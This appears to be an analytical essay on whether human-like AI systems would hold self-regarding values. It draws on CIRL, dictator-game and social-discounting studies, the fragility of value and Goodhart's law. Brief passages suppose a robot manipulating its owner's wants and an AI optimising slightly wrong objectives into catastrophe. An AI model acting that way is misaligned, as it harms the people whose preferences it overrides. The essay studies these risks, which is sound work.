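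The actress would also have chosen an equal split the night before the copying if she thought she was equally likely to wake up as either woman. Averaging the two possibilities gives an expected utility of 0.6 ln *x* + 0.6 ln(10 − *x*), which is highest when both get five units. The next morning, each woman wants 8.3 units for herself because she now knows which one she is, although her character hasn't changed.

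### Where does caring about oneself come from?

The discussion of Wei Dai's essay *Where do selfish values come from?* includes a starker version of this problem. One of two copies must choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before being copied, an egoist would want the copy that chooses to give the other the two units. But if that copy is still an egoist, it will take the one unit. The egoist therefore has a reason to become a different kind of agent before being copied.

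Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory, asks how a brain comes to favour one person, since nobody is born with a description of themselves in their head. He considers three ways to design a selfish agent. It could value its own perceptions, such as feelings of pleasure. Its designer could put a detailed description of that agent into its goals. Or it could start out caring about everyone, and stop caring about anybody who has not made the same observations it has.

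An agent that values its own perceptions would want to change itself before being copied, as the egoist does. So would an agent whose concern narrows with each observation. Before being copied, it cares about both future copies, but each copy stops caring about the other once they see different things. Wei Dai suggests that such an agent could freeze its present values. A human might instead decide that the narrowing was a mistake and return to earlier values. Someone who returned to the values they had before their first observation would no longer be selfish.

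This affects what the two actresses would want on reflection. They will divide the food equally if both return to the values of the night before, but if both freeze their values after waking, more thought will not resolve their dispute. Wei Dai doesn't know which choice is right. Functional identity doesn't settle the question, because it implies only that two people in the same state and circumstances would choose alike, and both could choose to freeze their values.

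A reader of the essay suggests that the brain needs only a way of pointing to whoever has it, not a detailed description of that person. He compares this to a number in a computer's memory that gives the location of some data. The number still refers to the same data if someone moves the whole computer, but on another computer it refers to whatever is at that location there. Likewise, an exact copy of a brain has the same pointer, so its "I" refers to the copy.

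According to one argument in the alignment literature, some preferences have to be about whoever holds them, because a brain sees only what is in front of its own eyes and moves only its own hands. Nerves connect Alice's brain to Alice's stomach and not to Bob's, so it would make little sense for her brain to care as directly about Bob's digestion as about hers. Her brain also has to keep itself supplied with energy to go on wanting anything.

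This shows that each person is usually best placed to look after their own body, but not that people must care more about themselves than about others. A lighthouse keeper tends his own lamp because it is the one he can reach, and he may care equally about ships everywhere. Similarly, Alice might eat when she is hungry because somebody has to feed her and she is the closest.

Human drives strengthen the argument. Eating rewards Alice when she is hungry, while Bob's meal rewards her only indirectly, if she is pleased to see him eat. If people come to want whatever has rewarded them, as Byrnes proposes, Alice will learn to want food for herself much more readily than food for Bob. Another of Wei Dai's readers suggests that people learn concern for others through emotional contagion, the tendency to feel what others seem to feel. Because feelings caught this way are usually weaker than one's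 own, people end up somewhat selfish. In the food example, stronger contagion would mean a higher *k*.

An AI with human drives would probably develop preferences about itself, even if no one intended it to. If its equivalent of hunger depended on its own power supply, it would learn to want electricity for itself, just as a child learns to want food. Researchers would have to measure how much people's wants for themselves outweigh their concern for others.

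### What would a machine learn by watching us?

Engineers might try to avoid this by building a machine without human drives and letting it learn human values by observation. It would soon learn that humans care about human suffering. In an online debate about AI alignment, one side argued that this value can be interpreted in three ways, and that a machine that adopted it would behave differently under each interpretation.

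| Reading | What people care about | What a machine with the same value would care about |
|---|---|---|
| De re | Humans, as one particular species | Humans |
| De dicto | Whatever meets some standard that humans meet | Whatever meets that standard, possibly AI systems more than humans |
| De se | "Us", their own kind | AI systems |

On this side of the debate, the de se reading is the most plausible, because evolution gives a simple reason to favour one's own kind. It would be a strange coincidence if people had instead singled out the human species itself as the object of nearly everything they care about, or if they had a separate standard for each concern and humans always happened to meet it. Proponents conclude that people must not give AI systems human values in their de se form.

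Replacing "us" with "humans" in the machine's values might not be enough to give it human values. People's various concerns for one another share a justification, that the others are like them. The machine would have a long list of concerns for humans without that justification, and might hold them dogmatically. The argument's final suggestion is that perhaps no AI can really have human values unless people accept it as human.

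A critic replied that inverse reinforcement learning, the usual method of learning from observation, does not have this problem. The machine watches what someone does and works out what that person is trying to achieve. If it watches a man reach for a cookie, it learns that this man should get a cookie. It would not conclude that it should get one itself unless its builders had deliberately designed it to. The critic accepted that vaguer plans, in which a machine learns human values and then wants the same things, might have a problem.

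The response was that the cookie example is too simple. To be useful, a machine would have to know why the man wants the cookie, how hungry he is and whether he is trying to lose weight. It would have to understand human values thoroughly without adopting them, and also support values it did not share. It was not clear that a rational agent could do both.

The critic is right about the method, and people learn others' preferences without sharing them more often than the response assumes. A vegetarian waiter can learn how each customer likes steak, and recommend a good one, without wanting any. The case for the de se reading is also weaker than it looks. Evolution may explain why people came to favour their own kind, but that does not determine how widely their learned concern extends. Byrnes's refusal to let anyone destroy a planet of faceless, gurgling aliens suggests that at least some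 compassion is for anything that can suffer.

Observing ordinary life can do little to settle whether people care about "us" or about "humans", because the two words usually refer to the same beings. The two readings differ only in unusual cases, such as how people treat animals. A functionally human machine would not have to interpret human concern from the outside, because it would have its own sense of who "we" are. That sense might include people if the machine had grown up with a human family, but might not if it had grown up among other machines.

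### Serving a wish without acquiring it

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) propose a way to tie a machine's objective to a person. A robot that watched its owner every morning could infer that she wants coffee, but, they write, "we don't want the robot to want coffee!" They therefore fix the robot's objective as maximising the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. Their co-author, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is closely associated with the general principle that a machine should serve a person's wishes without acquiring them.

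A robot *r* that copied the character of its human owner *h* would rank worlds by *u*(*w*, *r*) and want the coffee for itself. A cooperative robot ranks them by *u*(*w*, *h*), as its owner does. Her want de se becomes the robot's want de re about her, so the two agree about every outcome and gamble. If they had to divide the ten units of food from the earlier example, the robot would want her to have 8.3 and would keep the other 1.7 only because she would want it to have some.

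The robot does not know at first what she wants, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the situation as a game with two players. In each round, both players see the state of the world, *s*, and choose their actions, *a<sup>H</sup>* and *a<sup>R</sup>*. Both then receive the same reward,

*R*(*s*, *a<sup>H</sup>*, *a<sup>R</sup>*; *θ*)

where *θ* stands for what the human wants. She knows *θ*, while the robot has only a probability for each value it might have. The robot sees what she does and revises those probabilities. Neither player needs a separate instruction to teach or learn, because both get more reward if the robot understands her better.

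In their example, a woman wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth *θ* to her and each staple 1 − *θ*. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose *θ* is 0.51, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she thinks only about her own two items, she will make two paperclips. A robot that began with no idea of her tastes would guess that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, which are worth 45.9 to her. She does better to make one of each, although they are worth 0.02 less to her than two paperclips. If the robot infers that she has no strong preference, it will make 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

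Finding the best strategies takes a great deal of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced this computation by an exponential factor and removed the need to assume that the human acts perfectly rationally. In the paper's larger problems, the human still did better by teaching, and the robot did better by treating her actions as lessons.

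This design solves the problem of indexical preferences by making the robot unlike a human. If a thirsty woman wants the only cup of coffee for herself, she drinks it. A functionally identical machine in the same state would drink it too, or do whatever corresponds to drinking in its body, whereas a cooperative robot would hand it to her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a related contrast between AI systems and employees, who need incentives because they have desires of their own. They say misalignment in AI arises entirely because the machine does not know what its principal wants, since anyone who could write down the correct reward function could program it in. That would not be true of a functionally human machine. An exact copy of the coffee drinker would know her tastes perfectly from the moment it woke up, but it would still want the coffee for itself.

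To make a machine want things for others rather than for itself, engineers would have to alter the drives that reward it for its own comfort, safety and standing. Much of what a person comes to want develops from those drives, so it would be hard to keep the rest of human psychology intact. A devoted nurse may put her patients first for years, but she still wants to eat, to be thanked and to go home. A machine with none of those wants might make an excellent nurse, but it would not be functionally identical to her.

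The design also leaves open whose wishes the machine should serve. If the actress and her copy each had a cooperative robot, each robot would try to get 8.3 units of food for its owner, and the conflict would continue through the robots. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game has one human, though they say it could be extended to robots that serve a group of people with competing objectives.

Their game also assumes that *θ* never changes, whereas people's wants change with experience and other people's influence. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that human goals are not fully determined, and that it is very hard in principle to distinguish good advice from manipulation. If coffee were difficult to get, a robot might satisfy its owner more easily by persuading her to prefer water.

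## How much of what people want concerns themselves and those close to them?

According to one argument in the debate over AI alignment, most people with a machine that faithfully served their wishes would ask for things for themselves, their families and their friends, because they already spend most of their income that way. Proponents treat aligned AI as roughly a huge increase in everybody's wealth. They see little reason to expect that getting richer would change whom people spend money on, since people today are many times richer than their ancestors and have not become selfless.

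If this is right, much of the conflict between people, or between people and human-like machines, would remain even if they all had the same values.

### Household budgets

In figures for the median American household in 2019, voluntary gifts and charity made up 3.1% of spending. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reports a similar share for 2024. The average household spent $78,535 that year, including $26,266 on housing and $13,318 on transport. "Cash contributions" made up 2.9% ($2,292) and entertainment 4.6%.

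The 2.9% is a rough measure of generosity. It includes child support and alimony as well as gifts to churches and charities, but leaves out volunteering and the taxes that pay for other people's schools. The other 97% isn't all selfish spending, either. A mother of three pays rent on a home for four people, and her budget doesn't show how much of that rent she pays for her children's sake.

People also buy things for themselves partly because it is convenient. A man who buys his own groceries may be glad for his neighbour to eat well too, but expects the neighbour to do his own shopping. Convenience is a weaker explanation for why he mostly doesn't give money to people who can't afford enough food, since he could send it to them. The budgets are therefore good evidence about who benefits from people's money, but weaker evidence about how much people care about everyone else.

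### Dividing money with a stranger

Economists have tried to measure that concern more directly with the dictator game. One player, the "dictator", receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. Nobody can punish the dictator for keeping everything or reward him for sharing, so a dictator who cared only about how much money he got would give nothing.

Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of many such experiments found that dictators gave away 28.3% on average, and that 36% of them gave nothing. Those who gave anything therefore gave about 44% on average, close to an equal split. In the earlier example of the actress and her copy, a woman who gave the other's food a weight of *k* left the other a share of *k*/(1 + *k*). By that formula, giving 28.3% implies a weight of about 0.4.

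People differ greatly in how much they give, far more than women and men differ on average. *Are Women More Generous Than Men?* (Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson, 2020) collected 15,016 individual decisions from 53 studies. On average, women gave 4 percentage points more than men, or 0.16 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 25 points. The typical gap between two people picked at random is √2 times that, about 35 points.

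The average depends on whether the dictator can also take money from the other player, as some versions of the game allow. Engel reported that this option had no statistically significant effect. Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed his data and found that it mattered considerably, though his other results held up, according to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. The stakes are also usually small, and dictators generally haven't earned the money. Someone who gives away $3 of an unexpected $10 may not give away $30,000 of a $100,000 salary, and household budgets suggest that few people do.

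### How concern falls with distance

The other player in a dictator game is usually an anonymous stranger. In *Social Discounting* (2006), Jones and Rachlin measured how much people would give up for those they know, using a method that many later experiments have adopted. Participants imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, from their dearest friend or relative at number 1 to someone they barely know at number 100. They make a series of choices about one person on the list. For example, a participant might choose between $110 for himself alone and $75 each for himself and person 20. The experimenters vary the amount he would get alone until he switches. If he is indifferent at $110, he is willing to give up $35 so that person 20 gets $75.

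Jones and Rachlin found that the amount people would forgo fell along a hyperbola:

*v* = *V* / (1 + *cN*)

Here *N* is the other person's place on the list, *V* is the amount the participant would forgo for someone at distance zero, and *c* sets how steeply concern falls with distance. People whose concern falls less steeply also tend to give more in dictator games, which suggests the two methods measure something in common.

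In *Quantitative Cross-Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Discounting for Gains and Losses*, Stegall, Collette and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with 40 students in Texas, who chose between money for themselves and $75 for the other person. The hyperbola that best fitted the median answers had a *V* of $67 and a *c* of 0.055. An exponential curve, in which concern falls by the same percentage with each step down the list, fitted worse.

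| Place on the list | Amount forgone, hyperbola | Amount forgone, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $64 | $59 |
| 10 | $43 | $47 |
| 20 | $32 | $37 |
| 50 | $18 | $17 |
| 100 | $10 | $5 |

Under the hyperbola, concern falls quickly among friends and then levels off, so the students still care somewhat about an acquaintance. A version with one more parameter fitted even better, and it puts the amount they would give up for person 100 at about $14. None of these curves is evidence about the other eight billion people. If the hyperbola continued that far, the students would give up less than a millionth of a dollar for a stranger, which is hard to reconcile with what people give strangers in dictator games.

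Kinship matters as well as closeness. Rachlin and Jones (2008), in *Altruism Among Relatives and Non-Relatives*, found that people would forgo more for a relative than for a friend at the same place on a list ranked by closeness. A cousin may thus receive more than an equally close colleague because of a family tie that doesn't matter to people outside the family.

A few people have much flatter curves. Georgetown University describes an experiment in which Marsh and Vekaria compared 21 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger with 39 ordinary participants. The donors would sacrifice as much for the hundredth person on their list as the others would for about the twentieth. If both groups had the same *V*, the donors' *c* would be about a fifth of the usual value. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* reports that other groups of exceptional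 altruists also place unusually high value on the welfare of distant people. Some people therefore make little distinction between friends and acquaintances, and a copy of one of them would presumably do the same.

Most of these experiments use imaginary money, and all described so far concern gains. People seem less selfish about harm. The students in Stegall and colleagues' study were more willing to take a loss to spare someone else than to give up an equal gain. *Social discounting of pain* cites experiments in which people accepted pain to spare an anonymous stranger they would never meet again. Some would pay more to relieve another participant's pain than to relieve similar pain of their own. A machine with human values might therefore be much more reluctant to hurt people than to take money that could have gone to them.

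### Favouring one's own side in 60 countries

In the dictator game, selfishness and partiality are hard to tell apart, because giving to anyone costs the giver money. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) removed that cost in *Universalism*. They added questions to the 2020 Gallup World Poll, and 63,788 people in 60 countries answered them, most by telephone. The samples were nationally representative, and the countries contain about 85% of the world's population.

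Respondents imagined they had earned $1,000, adjusted for national income, but had to divide all of it between two other people with the same standard of living. One was a random stranger from their own country. The other was a relative, a friend, a neighbour, or someone of the same religion or ethnic background. Each respondent answered for two of these five relationships, and then divided another $1,000 between a stranger from their own country and one from anywhere in the world.

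Cappelen and colleagues asked respondents in 60 countries to divide money between a person on their own side and a more distant one. They call a person who always splits the money equally a universalist. On average, respondents gave about 63% to the person on their own side. About 27% of respondents divided the money equally overall, 60% gave their own side more but not everything, and 6% gave their own side everything. Family came first in 55 of the 60 countries.

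Half of the respondents had to say how they would divide the money if they did what they thought was morally right, and they gave their own side only 0.6 points less than the other half did. Most people who favour their family evidently don't think this is wrong. If they still hold that view after further thought, partiality will remain among their values on reflection, and a machine that helped them live up to their ideals would help them go on favouring their families.

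Average shares for the more distant person ranged from around 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia, but only 8.4% of the variation lay between countries. By the formula for the between-country share, two people from different countries would typically be about 4% further apart than two from the same country. Even if half of the variation were measurement error, the between-country share would be about 17%. This is close to the shares for rated values, so nationality predicts how partial someone is about as poorly as it predicts what they think important.

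Partiality is probably not fixed. People are less universalist in countries where extended families have historically been tightly knit. Cappelen and colleagues also compared age groups within countries, and migrants from different countries living in the same place, and both times found that people with more experience of democracy were more universalist. The results on democracy depend partly on how the researchers corrected suspicious answers, but they make it plausible that which people a human-like machine cared about would depend on whom it had grown up cooperating with.

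In 11% of the decisions, respondents gave less to their own side than to the stranger. Many of these answers seem to be mistakes, since the people who gave most to strangers in the survey were less likely to have helped a stranger in the past month. The researchers reversed the answers of about 7% of respondents, though most results were similar without the change.

The answers also predict behaviour only weakly, which is a more serious limitation. People who divided the money equally were just 6 percentage points more likely to have helped a stranger than people who gave everything to their own side. In the United States, however, people who gave more to strangers in questions like these also made more universalist choices with real money, and donated more to national and international organisations and less to local ones.

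### Different values or different beneficiaries?

Two people can disagree about money because one is more generous than the other or, like the actress and her copy, because each favours someone different. The dictator game lets us compare these disagreements in the same units. Suppose two people each say how they would divide a sum between themselves if the choice were theirs. The average person would keep 71.7%, so two average people, though equally generous, would together want 143.4%, which is 43 points more than there is. The typical difference in generosity between two people is smaller, about 35 points, and part of that comes from differences between experiments.

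If each player treated the other as a stranger, replacing one with an exact copy of the other would not reduce the average conflict. A copy is as selfish or generous as the original, so the two claims still add up to 143.4% on average. Copying would make some pairs more peaceful and others less, since an egoist would get on much better with someone very generous than with another egoist.

The same calculation is possible for the universalism survey. If two strangers must divide $1,000 between a friend of one and a friend of the other, and each wants 63% for their own friend, their combined claims come to 126% of the money. Cappelen and colleagues' figures for the spread of country averages imply a standard deviation of about 15 points among individuals, so the typical difference in partiality between two people is about 21 points.

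| | Average share given to the other side | Conflict between two equally generous people | Typical difference in generosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game: oneself or a stranger | 28% | 43 points | 35 points |
| Universalism survey: one's own side or a stranger | 37% | 26 points | 21 points |

In both cases, the conflict over who should benefit is somewhat larger than the difference in generosity. Measurement error inflates the last column, so the true difference in generosity is probably smaller.

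An exact copy would at first love the same people as the original, so the two would face only the kind of conflict in the first row. A human-like machine with its own upbringing would face both kinds with its neighbours.

These comparisons apply only when two people want the same limited thing. Two families who each spend a third of their income on housing both want a home for themselves, but their wants don't conflict if there are enough homes. Two people who disagree about abortion or the treatment of animals may want nothing for themselves, and dividing money between them would not settle their disagreement.

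Nobody has a common measure for both types of dispute. For example, we can't convert a point on a six-point scale of how important tradition is into dollars for a cousin. The evidence supports only the claim that when people divide scarce goods, who gets them causes more conflict than differences in generosity do. It is unknown whether it also causes more conflict than differences in values across the whole of life.

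### Would selfish wants run out?

All this evidence comes from a world in which most people want more money for themselves. One reply to the argument about spending is that this will change once everyone is vastly richer. A person can live in only so many houses, but someone who wants the universe to contain as much happiness as possible can use any amount of resources. On this view, people will satisfy their selfish wants and devote most of the remaining resources to impartial values.

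Today's budgets can't settle whether this is true. Imagine that Anna and Ben each divide their yearly spending between themselves and strangers. Anna's utility is

ln(own spending) + 0.03 × ln(amount given)

and Ben's is

ln(own spending) + amount given / $1,000,000

Anna gives away 0.03/1.03 of her money, or 2.9%, however rich she is. Ben values an extra dollar spent on himself more than a dollar given away until he is spending $1 million on himself, and he gives away every dollar beyond that.

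| Yearly spending | Anna gives | Ben gives |
|---|---|---|
| $78,535 | 2.9% | nothing |
| $2 million | 2.9% | 50% |
| $10 million | 2.9% | 90% |
| $1 billion | 2.9% | 99.9% |

On an average income, Ben looks completely selfish and Anna looks like a typical American, but with a billion dollars each, Ben gives away more than 30 times as much. They differ in how quickly the value of their own consumption falls compared with the value of helping others. Researchers can learn about that only by seeing how people's generosity changes as they get richer.

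The evidence so far gives little support to the idea that people become more generous as they get richer. People today are much richer than their ancestors, but it is not obvious that they give away a larger share of their income, and the question is still disputed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that cash contributions by American households fell from 2023 to 2024, while spending on housing, transport, food, insurance and healthcare rose. But these changes were small and cover only one year, so they are weak evidence.

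Richer people were also slightly less universalist in Cappelen and colleagues' survey, in both rich and poor countries. Average universalism was, if anything, lower in richer countries. These results are only indirect evidence about satiation. Respondents couldn't keep any of the money, so the survey could measure how partial the rich are to their friends, but not how much they want for themselves.

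People do not seem to become more generous when the sums are larger. *Delaying rewards has greater effect on altruism* confirms earlier findings that concern for others falls less steeply with distance when small amounts are at stake. Stegall and colleagues cite an experiment in which Japanese participants shared less when the researchers multiplied all the amounts by ten, while Americans shared about as much as before. Games with small stakes may therefore overstate generosity. But offering people a larger prize doesn't show how they would behave if they were rich, because a student who has never had $1,500 may keep it simply because it is a lot of money to them, as it wouldn't be to a millionaire.

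The best argument for the reply is that many conflicts between self-interest and compassion depend on how much people must give up to be compassionate. Most people eat meat, although many say they don't like causing animals to suffer. If an equally good substitute cost no more, they could act on their compassion without giving anything up. Enough wealth and technology might make many other kinds of kindness nearly as easy. But compassion could also require more sacrifice in some cases. For example, if AI systems that could suffer turned out to be more productive than those that couldn't, sparing them would mean giving up some of that productivity.

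Some selfish wants may also have no upper limit. A person who wants the best view in the city, or more money than his neighbours, wants something that not everyone can have. Someone who hopes to live for a million years could use a very large fortune. Rivals might spend most of their wealth on weapons and display, leaving little for anyone's values, selfish or not. But past competition has not consumed almost all wealth, and it has often increased wealth by encouraging people to invent better ways to produce things.

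Even if people's selfish wants were fully satisfied, their unselfish wants might still conflict over how to use the remaining resources. One person might want to fill distant planets with as many happy beings as they could support, while another might want to leave those planets as they are.

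## How much do small differences in values matter when one agent has great power?

Two people who disagree about how to use distant planets can usually divide them. If one of them could decide alone, the other would have to accept the decision. Some AI theorists fear a very powerful AI with slightly wrong values because they think even a small difference in values would be disastrous when one agent has that much power. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks why the same reasoning should not make people fear one another.

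### The fragility of value

According to Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality in detail. On this view, usually called the fragility of value, a future strongly optimised for slightly wrong values would be worth almost nothing by the right ones. Yudkowsky would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he could not understand, but he expects a future without that inheritance to be dull, like a universe full of paperclips.

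Yudkowsky's examples each remove one value from a mind that has all the others. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. A mind that wanted the right feelings, but did not care whether they were about anything real, might feel that it had helped a friend without helping anyone. A mind that placed no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries with no one conscious to enjoy them, though he is not sure that this last case is possible.

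He does not claim that every change would be fatal. *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities whose loss would be worst, and adds that humans might even want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved only those three.

Losing boredom altogether is also more than a small difference. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with noting that Yudkowsky's examples are unusual kinds of "slightly different". If people share nearly all their complex mental machinery, few lack a whole emotion that others have. Someone who gets bored half as easily as her neighbour still wants some variety.

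But people can reason their way out of a value they feel. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept a future in which everyone lived in an experience machine, which gives its user the illusion of a good life, or a future that repeated the best experience forever. They presumably get bored like everyone else, but they don't think boredom matters in the end. If Yudkowsky is right about fragility, a future these friends designed would be worth almost nothing to him.

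### Agreement on ordinary cases

The general argument for fragility is that two measures can agree in ordinary cases but diverge at the extremes. Longer novels tend to take longer to write, but the longest novel in a library probably did not take the most time. Economists call a related problem Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, applies this to morality. Nearly all moral systems agree that stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good, because people developed them to fit the same familiar cases. Alexander compares them to railway lines that share a track through a city and then run to towns far apart, because the systems diverge in unfamiliar cases.

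For example, classical utilitarians want to maximize total happiness minus suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. The amounts in this table are invented.

| Option | Happiness | Suffering | Classical score | Negative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world as it is | 100 | 40 | 60 | −40 |
| The same world with a disease cured | 105 | 30 | 75 | −30 |
| No sentient life | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
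| A galaxy of near-perfect bliss | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | −1,000 |

Both would vote to cure the disease, and they could work together for decades on projects like that. But given the power to choose any of the four options, the classical utilitarian would pick the galaxy and the negative utilitarian would pick the lifeless universe. Each would consider the other's choice worse than leaving the world as it is.

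### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith uses "atheism" to mean a refusal to trust that minds outside one's control will use power well. Yudkowsky's version distrusts AI systems but keeps some faith in human hearts. Carlsmith shows that several assumptions common in arguments about AI risk, taken together, leave little room for that faith:

1. If an agent optimises the future extremely hard for slightly wrong values, the result is almost worthless by the right ones.
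2. Some agent will in fact optimise the future that hard.
3. Reflection does not lead different agents to the same values. Someone with a false belief about where a cliff ends will find out, but nothing comparable corrects someone who wants the wrong thing.
4. People's values differ at least slightly.

It follows that most people would find a future run by almost anyone else about as worthless as one full of paperclips.

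Defenders of the first three assumptions usually apply them only to machines. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, predicts that the first artificial minds will be messy collections of improvised parts, with no clearly separate goal, and that what they end up wanting will depend on the details of how they resolve their inner conflicts. Carlsmith replies that human minds seem to fit that description too. Even classical utilitarians might split into factions that define perfect pleasure slightly differently, and each faction would see the others' ideal universe as a waste.

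If Bob and Sally are both egoists, each wants good things for themselves, so each would be a terrible ruler from the other's point of view. This conflict does not require any difference in character, since an egoist and her exact copy can have it too.

The same reasoning even gives people reason to distrust their future selves. Reading a book or falling in love slightly changes what someone values, so a person who believed all four assumptions ought to seize control of the universe before their values changed. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion. He thinks that a great many people would create a future far better than paperclips, and that the assumptions can be questioned in many ways. But anyone who applies the assumptions to machines and rejects the conclusion for humans has to explain how the two cases differ.

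### How much does a small difference cost?

The first assumption is easier to assess with numbers. Suppose a ruler is choosing among a million plans for a new capital, and she and one of her subjects each rate every plan. Both sets of ratings have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. They are also jointly normal, which means that each set, and any weighted sum of the two, follows a bell curve.

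The best of a million draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 4.86 standard deviations above the mean. The subject's expected rating of the ruler's favourite plan is therefore

0.9 × 4.86 = 4.38

If he had been the ruler, his own favourite would also have scored about 4.86. With someone else deciding, he gets only a tenth less than he could have had. Both of them do better when there are more options to choose from.

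| Number of plans | Ruler's rating of her favourite | Subject's expected rating of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 |
| 1 million | 4.86 | 4.38 |
| 1 billion | 6.09 | 5.48 |

The ruler's and the subject's ratings agree less among the plans the ruler likes best. The correlation is only about 0.54 among the ruler's top 1% of plans and about 0.36 among the top millionth. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that in cases like this the correlation falls to zero as selection becomes stricter, while the expected value of the true goal keeps rising without limit. They call this "benign" Goodhart. When selection is strict enough, the ruler's preferences are a poor guide to which of two plans the subject would like more, but the subject would be very happy with either.

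Divergence at the extremes is therefore not enough to make value fragile. The subject does badly only under some further assumption.

Power may bring new kinds of options. The calculation assumes that the correlation of 0.9 holds for every plan, but people learn how far they agree from ordinary choices. As Carlsmith states the argument, the correlation holds within a limited range of options and breaks down in the much larger range open to a very powerful agent. If the correlation among the new options were zero, the ruler's favourite would be no better for the subject than one picked at random. Likewise, the utilitarians' agreement about disease would be a poor guide to whether they agreed about galaxies.

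### Rare but enormous disagreements

The subject can also do badly even if the correlation stays the same. Suppose the ruler's rating of each plan equals the subject's rating plus an independent error that is heavy-tailed, meaning usually small but occasionally enormous. In a bell curve, an error twice as large as an already large one is vastly rarer, but in the heavy-tailed distribution used here, Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom, it is only about eight times rarer.

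If the errors are scaled so that the overall correlation is still 0.9, the largest of a million errors is typically above 30. No plan is anywhere near that good by the subject's standards, so the ruler almost always picks a plan she loves for reasons he does not share. He would rate that plan about 0.1 on average, compared with 4.38 in the earlier example.

Work on Goodhart's law supports this distinction. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of optimising a measure depends critically on how often the measure is very far from the true goal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers errors that are independent of the true goal. It shows that if the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true goal, selecting ever more strictly for the measure eventually achieves no more of the true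 goal, on average, than not selecting at all. If the error is light-tailed, the true goal can rise without limit.

The result can be worse than average if the error depends on the goal. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is lowest, and optimising the measure pushes the goal to its minimum. A ruler would make this kind of error if she especially liked plans that happened to hurt her subject.

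Nobody seems to have studied whether disagreements between people are heavy-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues did examine two reward models, which are trained to predict which chatbot answers people will prefer. One scored 16,000 answers written by a language model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. This suggests that its errors were light-tailed too. However, Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors in practice are independent of the true goal, and they expect that future reward signals could have heavier tails.

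Some human disagreements look heavy-tailed. A classical utilitarian gives the galaxy of bliss a score of almost a billion because he counts the billionth happy being as much as the first. Someone whose satisfaction has an upper limit cannot value any option that highly, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe they describe. People with limited wants would therefore be safer rulers than people with unlimited ambitions, even if those ambitions were unselfish.

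### Competition for the same resources

A small omission from an agent's objective can also do great harm when the things a person cares about compete for limited resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a machine whose objective includes only some of those things. The machine gains nothing by leaving resources for the things its objective omits, so if its optimisation converges, it drives those things to their lowest possible level.

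In their example, the designers of a website care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The site's value is the sum of its scores on these four. No score can be negative, and the squares of the scores cannot add up to more than 100. The best design scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. A system rewarded only for revenue and engagement raises those two scores to about 7.1 each and cuts the others to zero, for a total of 14.1.

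The designers lose 29% of the possible value, a serious but partial loss. They would lose everything if the site's value were the product of the four scores instead of their sum, because a single zero would make the site worthless. Yudkowsky's examples assume something like a product, in which no amount of pleasure makes up for a complete lack of novelty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss has no limit if the neglected things can get bad enough and gains elsewhere cannot compensate.

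It matters a great deal whether a ruler gives her subjects' interests a low weight or none at all. If Anna, who gives away 2.9% of her money however rich she is, owned a galaxy of 100 billion stars, she would give almost three billion of them to strangers, more than one for every three people alive, while a complete egoist would give them none. Anna is not very generous by ordinary standards, but strangers would be far better off under her than under the egoist, who is only slightly more selfish in absolute terms.

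People disagree about whether a slightly misaligned AI would be like Anna or like the egoist. If the machine had human drives, the evidence on human generosity would at least be relevant. More than a third of people gave nothing in the dictator game, so an engineer who copied someone at random would run a real risk of copying one of them.

### How much does a ruler need to know about her subjects?

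Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) defend a more pessimistic view in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes does worse for people than an agent that acts at random. For example, a robot with random controls falls over and stays there, while a superintelligent robot with a random goal rearranges the world to achieve that goal.

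The agent can avoid catastrophe only if its goal contains a great deal of information about what people want. In the simplest version of the model, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and only a small fraction *p* of outcomes turn out to be possible, but the designer does not know in advance which ones. If the goal lists only one safe outcome, that outcome will probably be impossible. The designer needs to list about 1/*p* safe outcomes, or a million if one outcome in a million is possible.

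The main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human preferences don't fit this assumption, since someone who would enjoy living in a peaceful town by a lake would probably enjoy the same town with one more street. Marklund and colleagues also consider an agent that can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. They argue that this agent would still need a prohibitive amount of information, but this version also rules out learning general principles that apply across very different situations.

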